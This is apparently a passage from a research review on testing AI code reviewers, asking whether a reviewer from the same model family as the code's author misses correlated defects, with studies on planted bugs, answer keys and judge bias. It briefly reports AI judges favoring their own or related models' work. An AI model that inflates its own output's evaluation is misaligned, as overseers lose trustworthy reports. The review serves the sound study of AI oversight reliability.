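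The planted bugs were harder for people to spot than the natural ones, and more severe on average, largely because of how the researchers chose them. A person had already caught every natural bug, whereas the contractors were told to check that an AI critic missed each planted bug at least once in three tries. This selection also makes it harder to compare reviewers fairly, because the critic used to select the bugs is then tested on ones it has already missed.

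Models can plant bugs far more cheaply than contractors, but they sometimes do it badly. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics et al., 2026) reports that some programs in an earlier benchmark, where GPT-4 had inserted the bugs, contained comments such as "Here is the bug". More than half of the benchmark's faulty Python programs could not be parsed.

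Szalontai and colleagues trained a model to plant bugs in correct programs, using 10,310 pairs of rejected and accepted answers by the same person to the same programming contest problem. The model planted 12,629 bugs. The researchers removed duplicates, programs that could not be parsed, heavily altered programs and any that still passed all their tests. The bugs should resemble the mistakes people make in programming contests, but not necessarily those of an AI author.

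### The author's own failed attempts

The direct way to collect an AI author's natural defects is to give it tasks with hidden tests and keep the programs that fail. *Tricky²* (2026) used planted bugs because its researchers considered natural ones infeasible to collect at scale. Public records rarely show which model wrote a piece of code, and many codebases are closed. An organization that runs the author model itself has neither problem. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a similar method used in training, which automatically turns an agent's failed attempts to fix bugs into new bugs for it to solve.

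The main drawback of testing on the author's own mistakes is that good authors rarely fail. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 failed 10 of 116 contest problems. At that rate, collecting 100 faulty programs would take about 1,160 problems. Running the model repeatedly on fewer problems would be easier, but many of the failures would then repeat the same mistake.

Natural defects also have less certain labels than planted bugs. A planted bug is a known change in a known place, but the only evidence of a natural defect is a failed test, and the test may be wrong. In 32 of 55 cases in the Django study by Shen and colleagues, the failing test checked behavior that the task may not have required. Someone also has to work out what the fault is before judging whether a reviewer's comment identifies it.

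| Source | Cost | Certainty of the label | Realism | What it reveals about one author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based mutants | Very low | High, if a test kills the mutant | Low | Nothing about its mistakes |
| Planted bugs | Low for models, high for people | High, if a test fails | Varies widely | Little, even if that author plants them |
| Historical fixes | Moderate, mostly for tracing | Moderate | High, for bugs that people noticed | Nothing, unless it wrote the change |
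| The author's failed attempts | Many runs, plus hidden tests | Depends on the tests | High, for the kind of task used | Which of its mistakes a reviewer misses |

### RTLReviewBench: real bugs and mutants in the same designs

These sources are hard to compare fairly because they usually differ in more than the bugs. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* tested five models on 100 rule-based bugs and 50 real bug-fix pull requests. The best model's F1 score fell from 0.847 on the rule-based bugs to 0.066 on the real ones. But the real changes were much longer (a median of 117 lines against 5), and a program had generated their answer key by marking the lines that each fix removed or altered. If the models saw the fixes as submitted, a reviewer that correctly found nothing wrong with the repaired code would have scored a miss. The same model scored 0.364 on another 50 real pull requests, for which people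 had prepared the answer key. Much of the drop may therefore come from the labels rather than from the bugs being real.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison using hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of its 114 pairs has a correct module that passes a simulation test and a faulty one that fails it, both for the same specification. In 97 pairs the faulty module is a real failure by Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, and in the other 17 an engineer planted the fault. The reviewer sees the specification and one of the two modules, and must label that module correct or buggy without running it.

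Mahmud tested twelve reviewers, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without extended thinking as two. Eleven each missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, and Llama 3.3 70B missed 26.3%. False rejection rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. In total, they rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. The two versions of Haiku did best, with 97.4% of their verdicts correct.

Some of the low miss rates come from rejecting most modules, including correct ones. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty modules but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. When Mahmud had it trace the circuit's behavior before giving a verdict, its false rejection rate fell to 19.3%, but its miss rate rose to 8.8%. Asking a model several times and taking the majority verdict didn't help. In a test of three models, about 93% of the modules got the same verdict all five times, so most of the errors were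 not random.

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant of the correct module, and so could compare natural bugs with mutants using the same specification, correct version and reviewers.

| Reviewers | Natural bugs missed | Mutants missed |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 42 (21.4%) | 4 of 42 (9.5%) |
| The other eleven | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |

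Reviewers missed about three times as many natural bugs as mutants. Ten of the twelve missed more natural bugs than mutants, GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural bugs. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because each changes one visible symbol, while a natural bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. Reviewers may also have seen the correct modules in training, since most come from a public benchmark. A mutant differs from the correct module in only one place, so a reviewer that had memorized the original could spot the change.

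The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this calculation treats the 504 verdicts as independent. They come from only 42 designs, and several reviewers can miss the same hard bug. The result also depends on the mutation rules. In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses involved a single rule, which swaps the two outcomes of a conditional expression. Reviewers missed 5.0% of the mutants this rule produced, almost the same as their miss rate on natural bugs. A different mix of rules could have made the gap much smaller or larger.

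The benchmark originally had 120 pairs. Mahmud found that in six of them the "faulty" module was logically equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Three of these modules contained an explicit delay that made their output lag behind the test's clock. The other three differed only at the instant the simulation started. Reviewers accepted the six modules in 59 of 72 verdicts, and those 59 acceptances made up half of all the apparent misses.

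Before the inspection, reviewers seemed to have a blind spot for one author, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Most appeared to miss 30–50% of its bugs. All of those apparent misses came from the three modules with delays, and nine of the twelve reviewers missed none of its other bugs. The same could happen in a test of a software author and reviewer if the author has a harmless habit that makes its code fail the tests. Every reviewer would then appear unusually bad at finding that author's defects.

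These hardware modules are between 6 and 134 lines long, and reviewers see each one whole, with a specification. A software pull request may touch many files and depend on code the reviewer never opens, so the miss rates can't be carried over to software. The finding that mutants can be easier to catch than natural bugs may well hold there too.

### Why mutants can't reveal a same-model gap

RTLReviewBench has no same-model pairs, because none of its reviewers is a Qwen model. Even with a Qwen reviewer, its mutants could not have revealed a same-model gap, because a mutation rule makes the same change whichever model wrote the code. If researchers tested two reviewers on one set of mutants and used the results for both authors, each reviewer's recall would be the same in both rows of the author-by-reviewer table. The gap would be zero, however much the models' real mistakes overlap.

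Researchers could instead apply the mutation rules to correct programs written by each model. A reviewer might then miss more mistakes in its own model's programs if it reads code in that style less critically. But the mistakes would still come from the rules, so the test could not show whether author and reviewer share a misunderstanding.

Another option is to make each kind of mutant as common as it is among a particular author's mistakes. The tool in *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) does this for students learning Prolog. In 16,000 generated programs, most kinds of bug were within two percentage points of their share among the students' real errors. A similar tool could probably match an AI author's overall mix of bugs, but Caridad's results suggest this wouldn't be enough, because the mix of bugs explained almost none of the gap between same-model and cross-model review.

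### Does a model plant the bugs it makes by accident?

Having each AI author plant a few hundred bugs would save researchers from waiting for natural failures, but the planted bugs may not resemble the natural ones. A model can presumably identify a bug it plants, while its natural defects often come from missing knowledge or a misreading. Planting also requires a working program to start from. In the classroom system that *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes, a model writes code for students, and the system runs hidden tests on it. Students get failing code as it is, but if the code passes, the same model adds a bug. The planted bugs therefore appear in tasks the model could do, unlike the natural ones.

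In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared planted bugs with an agent's own mistakes. They asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 either to plant a bug in an existing project or to add a feature without breaking anything. If the feature broke one of the project's tests, they recorded a natural bug. Three models then tried to fix both kinds.

| | Planted on purpose | Made while adding a feature |
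|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change, in tokens | 435 | 4,376 |
| Average number of files changed | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Bugs fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Bugs fixed by GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Bugs fixed by GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The planted bugs also differed from the natural ones in type. Most involved inconsistent stored data or code that changed a shared object by mistake, while the natural bugs were spread more evenly across types and looked more like bugs from real projects. So at least for this model and these instructions, planted bugs were a poor substitute for natural ones.

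The fix rates are harder to interpret. The natural bugs came with ten times as much new code, which could make them harder to fix even if the mistakes were no subtler. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, did better on the natural bugs. There is no sign that Claude had special trouble with its own natural mistakes, since its fix rate was 13.2 points lower on natural bugs than on planted ones, while GPT-5's was 14.4 points lower. But the models received a description of each bug before trying to fix it, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed the bugs in a review.

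### Testing each model's bugs against each model's checks

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, propose testing for shared blind spots with planted bugs instead of natural defects. They study automated checks, which are short programs that decide whether an agent's work is acceptable. Models increasingly produce both the work and the checks, and a model that omits a case from one may omit it from the other. They suggest having model A plant bugs, then running them first against A's checks and then against model B's. If more bugs get past A's checks than B's, shared authorship may be the reason.

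As described, this test fills only one row of the table, and A's checks might simply be worse than B's. Running bugs planted by B against both sets of checks would complete the table and make it possible to calculate the same-model gap. The bugs would still be limited to ones that the models planting them could think of. Using each model's failed attempts instead would make the test more realistic, and replacing the checks with reviewers would make it the measurement needed for code review.

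Bhardwaj and colleagues have not run this experiment, but another of their results shows why a set of defects shouldn't be reused indefinitely. They used a collection of mutants to find and repair 47 faulty checks, after which none of the 209 harmful mutants got through. When they tried a new type of mutant without changing the checks again, 14 of 60 (23.3%) got through. The first collection could no longer reveal the faults that remained. An AI reviewer's prompt can likewise be tuned to a set of known bugs, so its final score should come from defects that nobody used during the tuning.

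### Removing defects that the tests already catch

In most projects, automated tests run before a change can merge. If a test catches a defect, the author has to fix it whether or not the reviewer notices. The reviewer matters for the defects those tests miss, and its recall on them may be much lower than its recall on all defects.

Suppose an author introduces 100 defects and the project's tests catch 60. In an experiment that includes all 100, the reviewer finds 54 of those 60 and 16 of the other 40, so its recall is 70%. A team that relied on this figure would expect 12 of the 40 defects that the tests miss to escape review as well. But 24 would escape, because the reviewer's recall on those defects is 40%. The distortion is greater if the reviewer can run the tests itself, since it then gets credit for reporting failures that the team would have seen anyway.

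Many collections contain only bugs that make tests fail, which are the wrong kind for testing a reviewer. Every bug that Sonwane and colleagues collected breaks an existing test. *BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) keeps a planted hardware bug only if it causes at least two test failures. This makes sense for training models to fix bugs or studying how to locate them, because both start from a visible failure. For review, such bugs are usable only if the team wouldn't have run the failing tests before merging.

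Building a suitable test set therefore requires two groups of tests. The first is the project's normal tests, and a defect stays in the set only if it passes them all. The second group is hidden and more thorough, and a defect counts as real only if it fails at least one of these tests. In the library example, the mutant with `fee > 21` belongs in the set because it passes both of the project's tests but would fail a hidden test for seven days at a rate of 3. The mutant that adds instead of multiplying does not belong. Dong's 110 faulty functions meet both conditions, because they passed the tests visible to the author model and failed hidden ones.

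Historical bugs discovered after a merge have usually passed the project's tests, and they have escaped any human review. Yang and colleagues' results suggest these bugs are harder to find. Their best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging but 64.2% of those found later. Some of this difference could come from errors in tracing the later bugs, a step the earlier ones didn't require.

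## Deciding which defects were really caught or missed

A test set lists known defects, but a reviewer returns comments in ordinary language, so a person or a program has to match comments to defects before anyone can count misses. The miss rate depends on the matching method and on whether the list is complete.

### The right line and the wrong fault

Take the library function again, in the version that lets a fee of 21 through:

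```python
def late_fee(days, rate):
    fee = days * rate
    if fee > 21:
        fee = 20
    return fee
```

The defect is on line 3, which should compare the fee with 20. Suppose a reviewer comments on line 3 that a negative number of days would give a negative fee, and suggests adding a lower limit. The comment is fair and refers to the right line, but if the author follows it, the code will still charge some borrowers 21.

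Many matching rules would count this as a catch. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* automatically accepts a comment if it names the right file, falls within five lines of the defect and has a compatible label, such as "bug" for a logic error. These automatic checks settled about 70% of its cases, and a Claude model judged the rest, giving half credit for partial matches. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) averages scores for location similarity and meaning similarity, so a comment in exactly the right place can make up for describing a different problem.

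Song counted a comment as matching an error if it scored at least two points. A comment got three points for naming the exact line (or one for coming within five lines), up to four for sharing keywords with the description of the error, and one for naming the right type of error. The comment about negative fees would match on its line number alone.

Keyword matching can also miss a catch when the review and the error description are in different languages. Song's error descriptions were in Korean. In the first run, 20 of the 30 reviews by a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 were in English, while the other reviewers wrote mostly in Korean. The keyword rule may therefore have undercounted Claude's catches. Claude had also written the material under review, so this difference in language could look like a weakness in same-model review.

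Other studies have a model compare the meanings. *PROBE* asks its judge whether fixing the root cause of either problem would also fix the other. Adding a lower limit wouldn't change the 21, so the comment would not match. In a test with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the judge found 97.6% of them, and 98.8% of the matches it reported were right.

### How much the rule changes recall

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a strict rule to 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a known security flaw. (They are not the group that built CRBugBench.) Their benchmark, SecPRBench, credits a comment only if it explains what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which safeguard is missing or wrong. One nine-line change to curl, a data-transfer tool, left a pointer to memory that the program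 later releases. All eight AI reviewers commented on the right file, but four described a memory leak, which is almost the opposite fault, and the three GPT models described a logic bug.

On average, the eight reviewers explained 63% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer had commented on a file involved in the flaw but described a different problem. Counting those comments as catches would cut the average miss rate from 37% to 12%. The reviewers also read versions of the same changes with the flaw fixed. Matching by location would have credited about three-quarters of those reviews with finding a flaw that was no longer there.

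A lenient rule can also hide a same-model gap. Suppose two reviewers each comment on the right line for 65 of an author's 100 defects. The reviewer that runs on the author's own model explains 40 of them correctly, and the other explains 55. Both reviewers have a recall of 65% if a match requires only the right line, but 40% and 55% if it also requires a correct explanation.

Which rule is fairer depends on what happens after the review. A person who looks at line 3 because of the comment about negative fees may notice the 21, but an agent that only does what each comment asks will not. A team that uses such an agent therefore needs the strict rule. Mahmud's hardware benchmark avoids matching by asking only for a verdict, but this credits a reviewer that rejects faulty code for the wrong reason.

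Strict judges make mistakes too. In another curl case, a reviewer correctly explained that the program failed to clear an old value, but called the result a dangling pointer and cited a different place in the code from the reference description. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the comment, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it because of those differences. Yang and colleagues checked the comment by hand and agreed with Opus.

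The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also affect the results. Pereira and colleagues had three models judge the same comments under three different prompts. When GPT-5.2 reviewed each change once, its measured recall ranged from 21.8% to 31.0% depending on the judge and prompt. The share of its comments judged useful ranged from 15.4% to 99.1%, so that figure is almost meaningless unless the judge is held fixed. The "lenient" prompt wasn't always more lenient, since GPT-5.4 credited slightly fewer defects under it than under the "strict" one (23.6% against 24.7%).

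Human judgments are not a firm standard for deciding whether a review comment caught a defect. Pereira and colleagues asked three developers to sort 60 comments into hits on the known defect, other valid suggestions, and noise. Each pair of developers agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority label on 71.7%. Most of its errors were hits that it labeled as valid suggestions, which would make recall look lower than it is. Zheng and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human judgments and got the best agreement by asking a model whether a comment identifies one specific defect. Agreement ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 across models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

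### Judges and answer keys from the same family

The judge may be related to a model under test. In SecPRBench, the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the eight reviewers. Another reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, drafted most of the reference descriptions.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favored models trained on data from a related model. The bias score averaged 23.6% when the judge had generated the data itself, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when the generator came from a different series in the same family. But the direction of the bias varies. In *Play Favorites*, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own work, some weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own work down. These studies asked judges to rate quality, and deciding whether a comment matches a written defect description probably leaves less room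 for favoritism.

Yang and colleagues found little sign that Opus 5.5 favored its own results when acting as the judge. When they replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 5.5 as the judge, Opus's results changed on only seven flaws, four in its favor and three against. However, both judges are Claude models, so this comparison can't reveal a bias they share.

A judge from an unrelated company can help show whether another judge favors its own company's models. In Pereira and colleagues' data, one GPT-5-mini reviewer was credited with 37.4% of the defects with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 35.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 28.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's figure was the outlier, so the gap between it and GPT-5.4's is not good evidence that GPT-5.4 favored a model from its own company.

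Some of this bias cancels out of the same-model gap. If a judge is equally generous to one reviewer's comments regardless of who wrote the code, it raises that reviewer's whole column, and the gap removes differences between columns. A biased answer key is worse because it can affect a single cell.

Suppose Claude writes code with 50 defects, of which a Claude reviewer finds 25 and a GPT reviewer finds 30. Another Claude model drafts the answer key and leaves out ten defects because it doesn't recognize them as faults. The Claude reviewer missed all ten, perhaps for the same reason, but GPT found eight of them. Against the remaining 40 defects, Claude's recall is 62.5% (25 of 40) and GPT's is 55% (22 of 40). Claude now looks like the better reviewer of its own code, and GPT's other eight correct findings count as false alarms.

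### Defects that nobody found

Many answer keys contain only defects that the reviewers found and someone then confirmed. A defect that every reviewer misses never enters the key, so it doesn't count against any of them. Greptile's list of known bugs has a similar gap. These gaps are a serious problem for measuring dependence, because shared weaknesses would lead reviewers to miss the same defects.

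SecPRBench's flaws come from public security records, so its answer key includes 23 that all eight reviewers missed. If the reviewers' misses were independent, we would expect about 0.05 such flaws, although some of the excess surely reflects flaws that are hard for any reviewer. Opus 5.5 found at least six of the 23 in a more elaborate security-review setup, so they weren't all undetectable. If the key had contained only the 242 flaws that at least one reviewer found, the best reviewer, Grok 4.6, would have had a recall of 85.5% instead of 78.1%.

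The effect was much larger in *PROBE*, where agents searched whole projects for bugs that maintainers later fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna found 7.6% of these bugs, but on average 57% of what one Luna run reported also appeared in another. Using one run as the answer key for another would therefore have put Luna's recall at 57%. Switching models helped little, since other models found about 5% of the bugs that all nine Luna runs missed, compared with 87% of those that all nine found.

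### Stone's review records

In *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, Stone (2026) analyzed two months of reviews at one software team, from April to June 2026. Two to four models independently reviewed each work item, and a person then reconciled their reports into a list of confirmed issues. Stone used the 18 items that contained code and had such a list. The lists contained 154 issues in total, and one list was empty. Eight model versions from five companies took part, and each criticized and revised its own report before submitting it.

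| Model | Confirmed issues in the code it reviewed | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 64.3% | 46–79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 61.1% | 45–75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 111 | 59.5% | 50–68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 58.1% | 43–72% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 88 | 51.1% | 41–61% |
| Kimi k2.6 | 100 | 47.0% | 38–57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 46.9% | 35–59% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 39 | 15.4% | 7–30% |

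A typical model found about half of the issues. Gemini 3.1 was clearly the weakest, but the table doesn't support ranking the other models, because their intervals overlap and no item went to all eight models. Of the issues found, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model, 43 by two, 10 by three, and 14 by four.

Stone concludes that one model's review is incomplete and that models from other companies find much of what it misses. The data support this for the issues on the list. But the list consists almost entirely of issues the models found, so the recall figures are upper bounds. Stone acknowledges this, and reports that severe defects sometimes got past several rounds of review by several models.

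Stone also estimates how much each additional company's models add. One company's models found 33.6% of the 154 issues on average, and two companies' models found 57.1%. Part of that increase comes from issues in code that the first company's models didn't review, which the calculation counts as misses. Qwen, for example, found 51.1% of the issues in the code it reviewed, but only 29.2% of all 154.

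In the same-model reviews, Claude Opus read code that Opus had written in a separate session. On two items, the Opus reviewer missed defects that other companies' models caught. But Opus reviewers were the only ones to find six confirmed issues, including the most consequential defects that the rest of the panel missed. Stone's figures imply that same-model reviews found 37 of 77 issues, or 48%, which is close to the typical result. Stone doesn't give the other models' recall on those items, so these figures can't show whether there is a same-model gap.

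Stone recalculated the results without these reviews, in case they shouldn't count as independent. This removed the six issues that only Opus had found from the answer key, leaving 148, although those six were just as real as before. The share found by only one model rose to 59.5% (88 of 148), because seven other issues lost one of their two finders. Opus 4.7 had no data left, and Opus 4.8 had one item, on which it found 11 of 15 issues.

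A Claude model also helped draft the lists of confirmed issues, so for some items Claude had written the code, reviewed it and helped decide which findings were real. A maintainer checked the lists, and Stone treats the direction of any resulting bias as unknown.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists have long estimated the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many in a second catch carry marks. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* applies the same method to software inspection, with two inspectors in place of the two catches. If the first finds $n_1$ defects, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

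$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 defects and reviewer B finds 25, of which 15 are the same. A found 15 of B's 25 defects, or 60%. If A is equally likely to find the defects B missed, its 30 defects are 60% of the total, so the estimated total is 50. Together they found 40, which leaves ten that both missed. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes using such an estimate to decide whether to inspect the work again.

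The calculation assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent, which is what we want to test. The findings are consistent with any total of 40 or more defects, and each total implies a different degree of dependence.

| Defects in the code | Missed by both | A's recall | B's recall | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (only what they found) | 0 | 75% | 63% | −0.45 |
| 50 (capture-recapture) | 10 | 60% | 50% | 0 |
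| 80 | 40 | 38% | 31% | 0.31 |

The first row is what a union answer key would give. It makes the misses look negatively correlated, because the key lists only defects that A or B caught, so B caught every listed defect that A missed. For the same reason, Stone's low overlap between models is weak evidence that their errors are uncorrelated, although the paper interprets it that way.

If the real total is 80 defects, the reviewers should both find about 9.4 of the same ones by chance. They both find 15, 1.6 times as many, so the estimate of 50 is too low by the same factor. A shared misunderstanding would cause this, but so would a mixture of easy and hard defects, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. As long as the reviewers' detections are positively correlated, the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

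Song's experiment provides a check on the formula, because the true total was 150 errors. In the first run, a fresh session of Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. The formula gives a total of 102, which implies that the pair missed 17 errors, but they actually missed 65. The estimate is worse for two Claude reviews, whose figures imply a total of no more than 77.

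The estimate also depends on the rule for deciding which of A's findings match B's. If three of the 15 shared findings were really different faults on the same lines, the overlap would be 12 and the estimate 62.5. With more reviewers, the estimate can account for some defects being easier to find than others. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* recommends a model that does this, but finds no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

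### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Latent class models try to do without an answer key entirely. They treat whether each change is faulty as an unknown, and look for the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. Let π be the share of changes that are faulty, and let reviewer *i* approve faulty changes at rate $f_i$ and reject sound ones at rate $r_i$. If three reviewers err independently once we know whether a change is faulty, then

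$$P(\text{all approve}) = \pi f_1 f_2 f_3 + (1-\pi)(1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3)$$

Three reviewers can produce eight combinations of verdicts, each with an equation like this one. Because the eight probabilities add up to one, only seven of the equations are independent. There are also seven unknowns, so we can generally solve for them. With two reviewers there are only three independent equations for five unknowns, so we can't solve for them all.

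The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose 100 of 200 changes are faulty, and all three reviewers approve the same 20 faulty ones but are otherwise always right. Because they never disagree, the method would estimate that 80 changes are faulty and that each reviewer's false approval rate is zero, when the real rate is 20%.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that the independence assumption is untenable for language models, because they share training data, benchmarks and training methods. Without that assumption, the verdicts can only narrow the error rates to a range. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead includes the dependence in the statistical model, using terms for the links between pairs of judges. Before adding them, it recommends checking whether correlations remain after allowing for uncertainty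 about the right answers. It also suggests using a small set of labeled examples to decide how complex the statistical model should be.

Even repeated judgments by one model need this kind of correction. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that treating them as independent produces error rates that are too low and confidence intervals that are too narrow. It adds one parameter for the correlation, but still advises labeling a small sample by hand before relying on the model. It also notes that other methods can use a random sample of reliable labels to estimate an overall rate, such as a miss rate, under weaker assumptions. A team that wants one reviewer's miss rate on one author's code would therefore probably learn more from thoroughly checking a random sample of changes than from collecting more AI verdicts.

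## Separating a shared model from shared context and unequal skill

Suppose a team has counted misses carefully and found that its reviewer catches fewer of the author's defects than an outside model does. The reviewer may miss more because it runs on the same model as the author and has the same blind spots. The two reviewers may also have been given different material, or the outside model may be better at finding bugs. The right remedy depends on the cause. Opening a new session or attaching the requirement takes almost no effort, while changing models can mean a new supplier and possibly a weaker reviewer.

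### The argument for a different model

The case for choosing a reviewer from another model family has four premises:

1. Models of one family share much of their training.
2. Shared training gives them the same weaknesses.
3. The weakness that leads a model to write a defect also keeps it from noticing that defect in review.
4. Models from other families don't have that weakness.

If all four are true, an outside reviewer should catch more of the author's defects than a related reviewer of equal skill. A team can't use this argument to decide what to do when the reviewers' skills are unequal, as they usually are.

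The first premise is trivially true when author and reviewer are the same model. It is vaguer when they are only in the same "family", because nobody has settled how much training two models must share to belong to one. Lu and colleagues put a base model and its post-trained version (trained further, for instance to follow instructions) in separate families because the two often behave very differently. A team that groups models by company is using a much looser definition.

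Swapping the reviewer can change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the conversation in its context, the information it has about the task, and its skill all at once, so each needs its own comparison.

| What changes | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Two equally skilled models, each in a new session with the same prompt and files |
| Conversation | One model, judging the same code as its own earlier reply and as outside material |
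| Information | One model in new sessions, with and without the requirement or the author's working notes |
| Skill | Outside models of different strength, reviewing the same defects in the same setup |

Equally skilled models are hard to find, but researchers can adjust for differences in skill by having every reviewer check code from every author under the same conditions.

Informal comparisons rarely meet these standards. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) describes running Codex and Claude Opus on the same commit with the same prompt. Codex reported six findings graded "S" for severity, and Opus reported one. The paper warns against reading this as a family effect because only Opus could execute code, it used about twice as many tokens, and nobody had run either model twice to see how much its findings vary by chance.

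### Do models of one family share weaknesses?

The most direct test of the second premise comes from outside programming. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, with the first agent handing its work to the second. The first agent ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same company, or Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 6,000 tasks for each pairing. Fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, determined whether each agent had failed.

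| Second agent | Fails overall | Fails when the first agent fails | Both fail, as a share of tasks where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Same company, different model | 50.8% | 97.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different company | 36.9% | 87.3% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails with its odds of failing when the first succeeds, so a ratio of 1 means no association. Two copies of the same model both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The association was much weaker between two different models from the same company. Pairing models from different companies made no clear further difference, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

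The third column is the most relevant for a team that wants a backup. Ministral's failures were less closely associated with the first agent's than an identical copy's were, but because Ministral is a weaker model, it failed on more of the tasks that the first agent got wrong than the copy did. Gemma, which failed about as often overall as the copy, succeeded on 12.7% of the tasks that the first agent got wrong, a small improvement over the copy's 8.0%.

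A poor handoff can itself make the second agent fail, which inflates all of these figures. However, changing the model also reduced the association in two other arrangements, where the agents worked separately. More seriously, the study used only one substitute model from the same company and one from another, so it can't support a general rule about suppliers. Neither agent reviewed the other's work, and Bhardwaj and colleagues point out in *Bounded Loops* that these results compare one worker with another, not a worker with a checker.

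Other evidence also suggests that having the same developer is at best a rough guide to whether two models make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from one developer share wrong answers somewhat more often, but that high accuracy matters at least as much. In a small test, Zietsman (2026) had four AI products review five short functions, each of which broke a specialist rule that the code didn't state. The table shows how many of five reviews caught each bug.

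| Function | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Trading day for natural gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 come from different companies but caught and missed the same bugs. Amazon Q was running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Zietsman says Amazon had tuned for its own product, and it missed bugs that the newer Claude caught every time. Five planted bugs are too few to establish how common such cases are, but they show that whether two models are related doesn't determine whether they miss the same bugs.

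The table is also evidence against the fourth premise. If Claude had written the fuel function, switching to a GPT-5.4 reviewer would not have helped, and for the diagnosis codes none of the alternatives would have. Outside models also have gaps. Song sorted by keyword the 1,995 false alarms that outside models raised about Claude's work, and 136 were complaints that some feature or tool familiar to Claude didn't exist.

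### Does the weakness that causes a defect also hide it?

The fuel function shows how this could happen. Zietsman had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft (30 and 45 minutes). In all five reviews, Claude gave the swapped values as the official rule and called the code correct. A model that gets the rule wrong in this way would presumably write the same bug and then approve it.

Testing the third premise properly requires mistakes that the model really made. It also requires separating what the model knows from where it meets the mistake, since a model might overlook an error in its own reply that it would notice in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the second effect by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer. In the other, the wrong answer is the start of the model's own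 reply, which the model then continues. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in how often the model goes on to reach the right answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Across 14 open models that don't use extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This is the share of a model's demonstrated ability to correct errors that disappears when the error is in its own reply, not the share of all errors it fails to correct. For example, a model with this blind spot that corrects 60% of the errors in a user's message would correct only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply.

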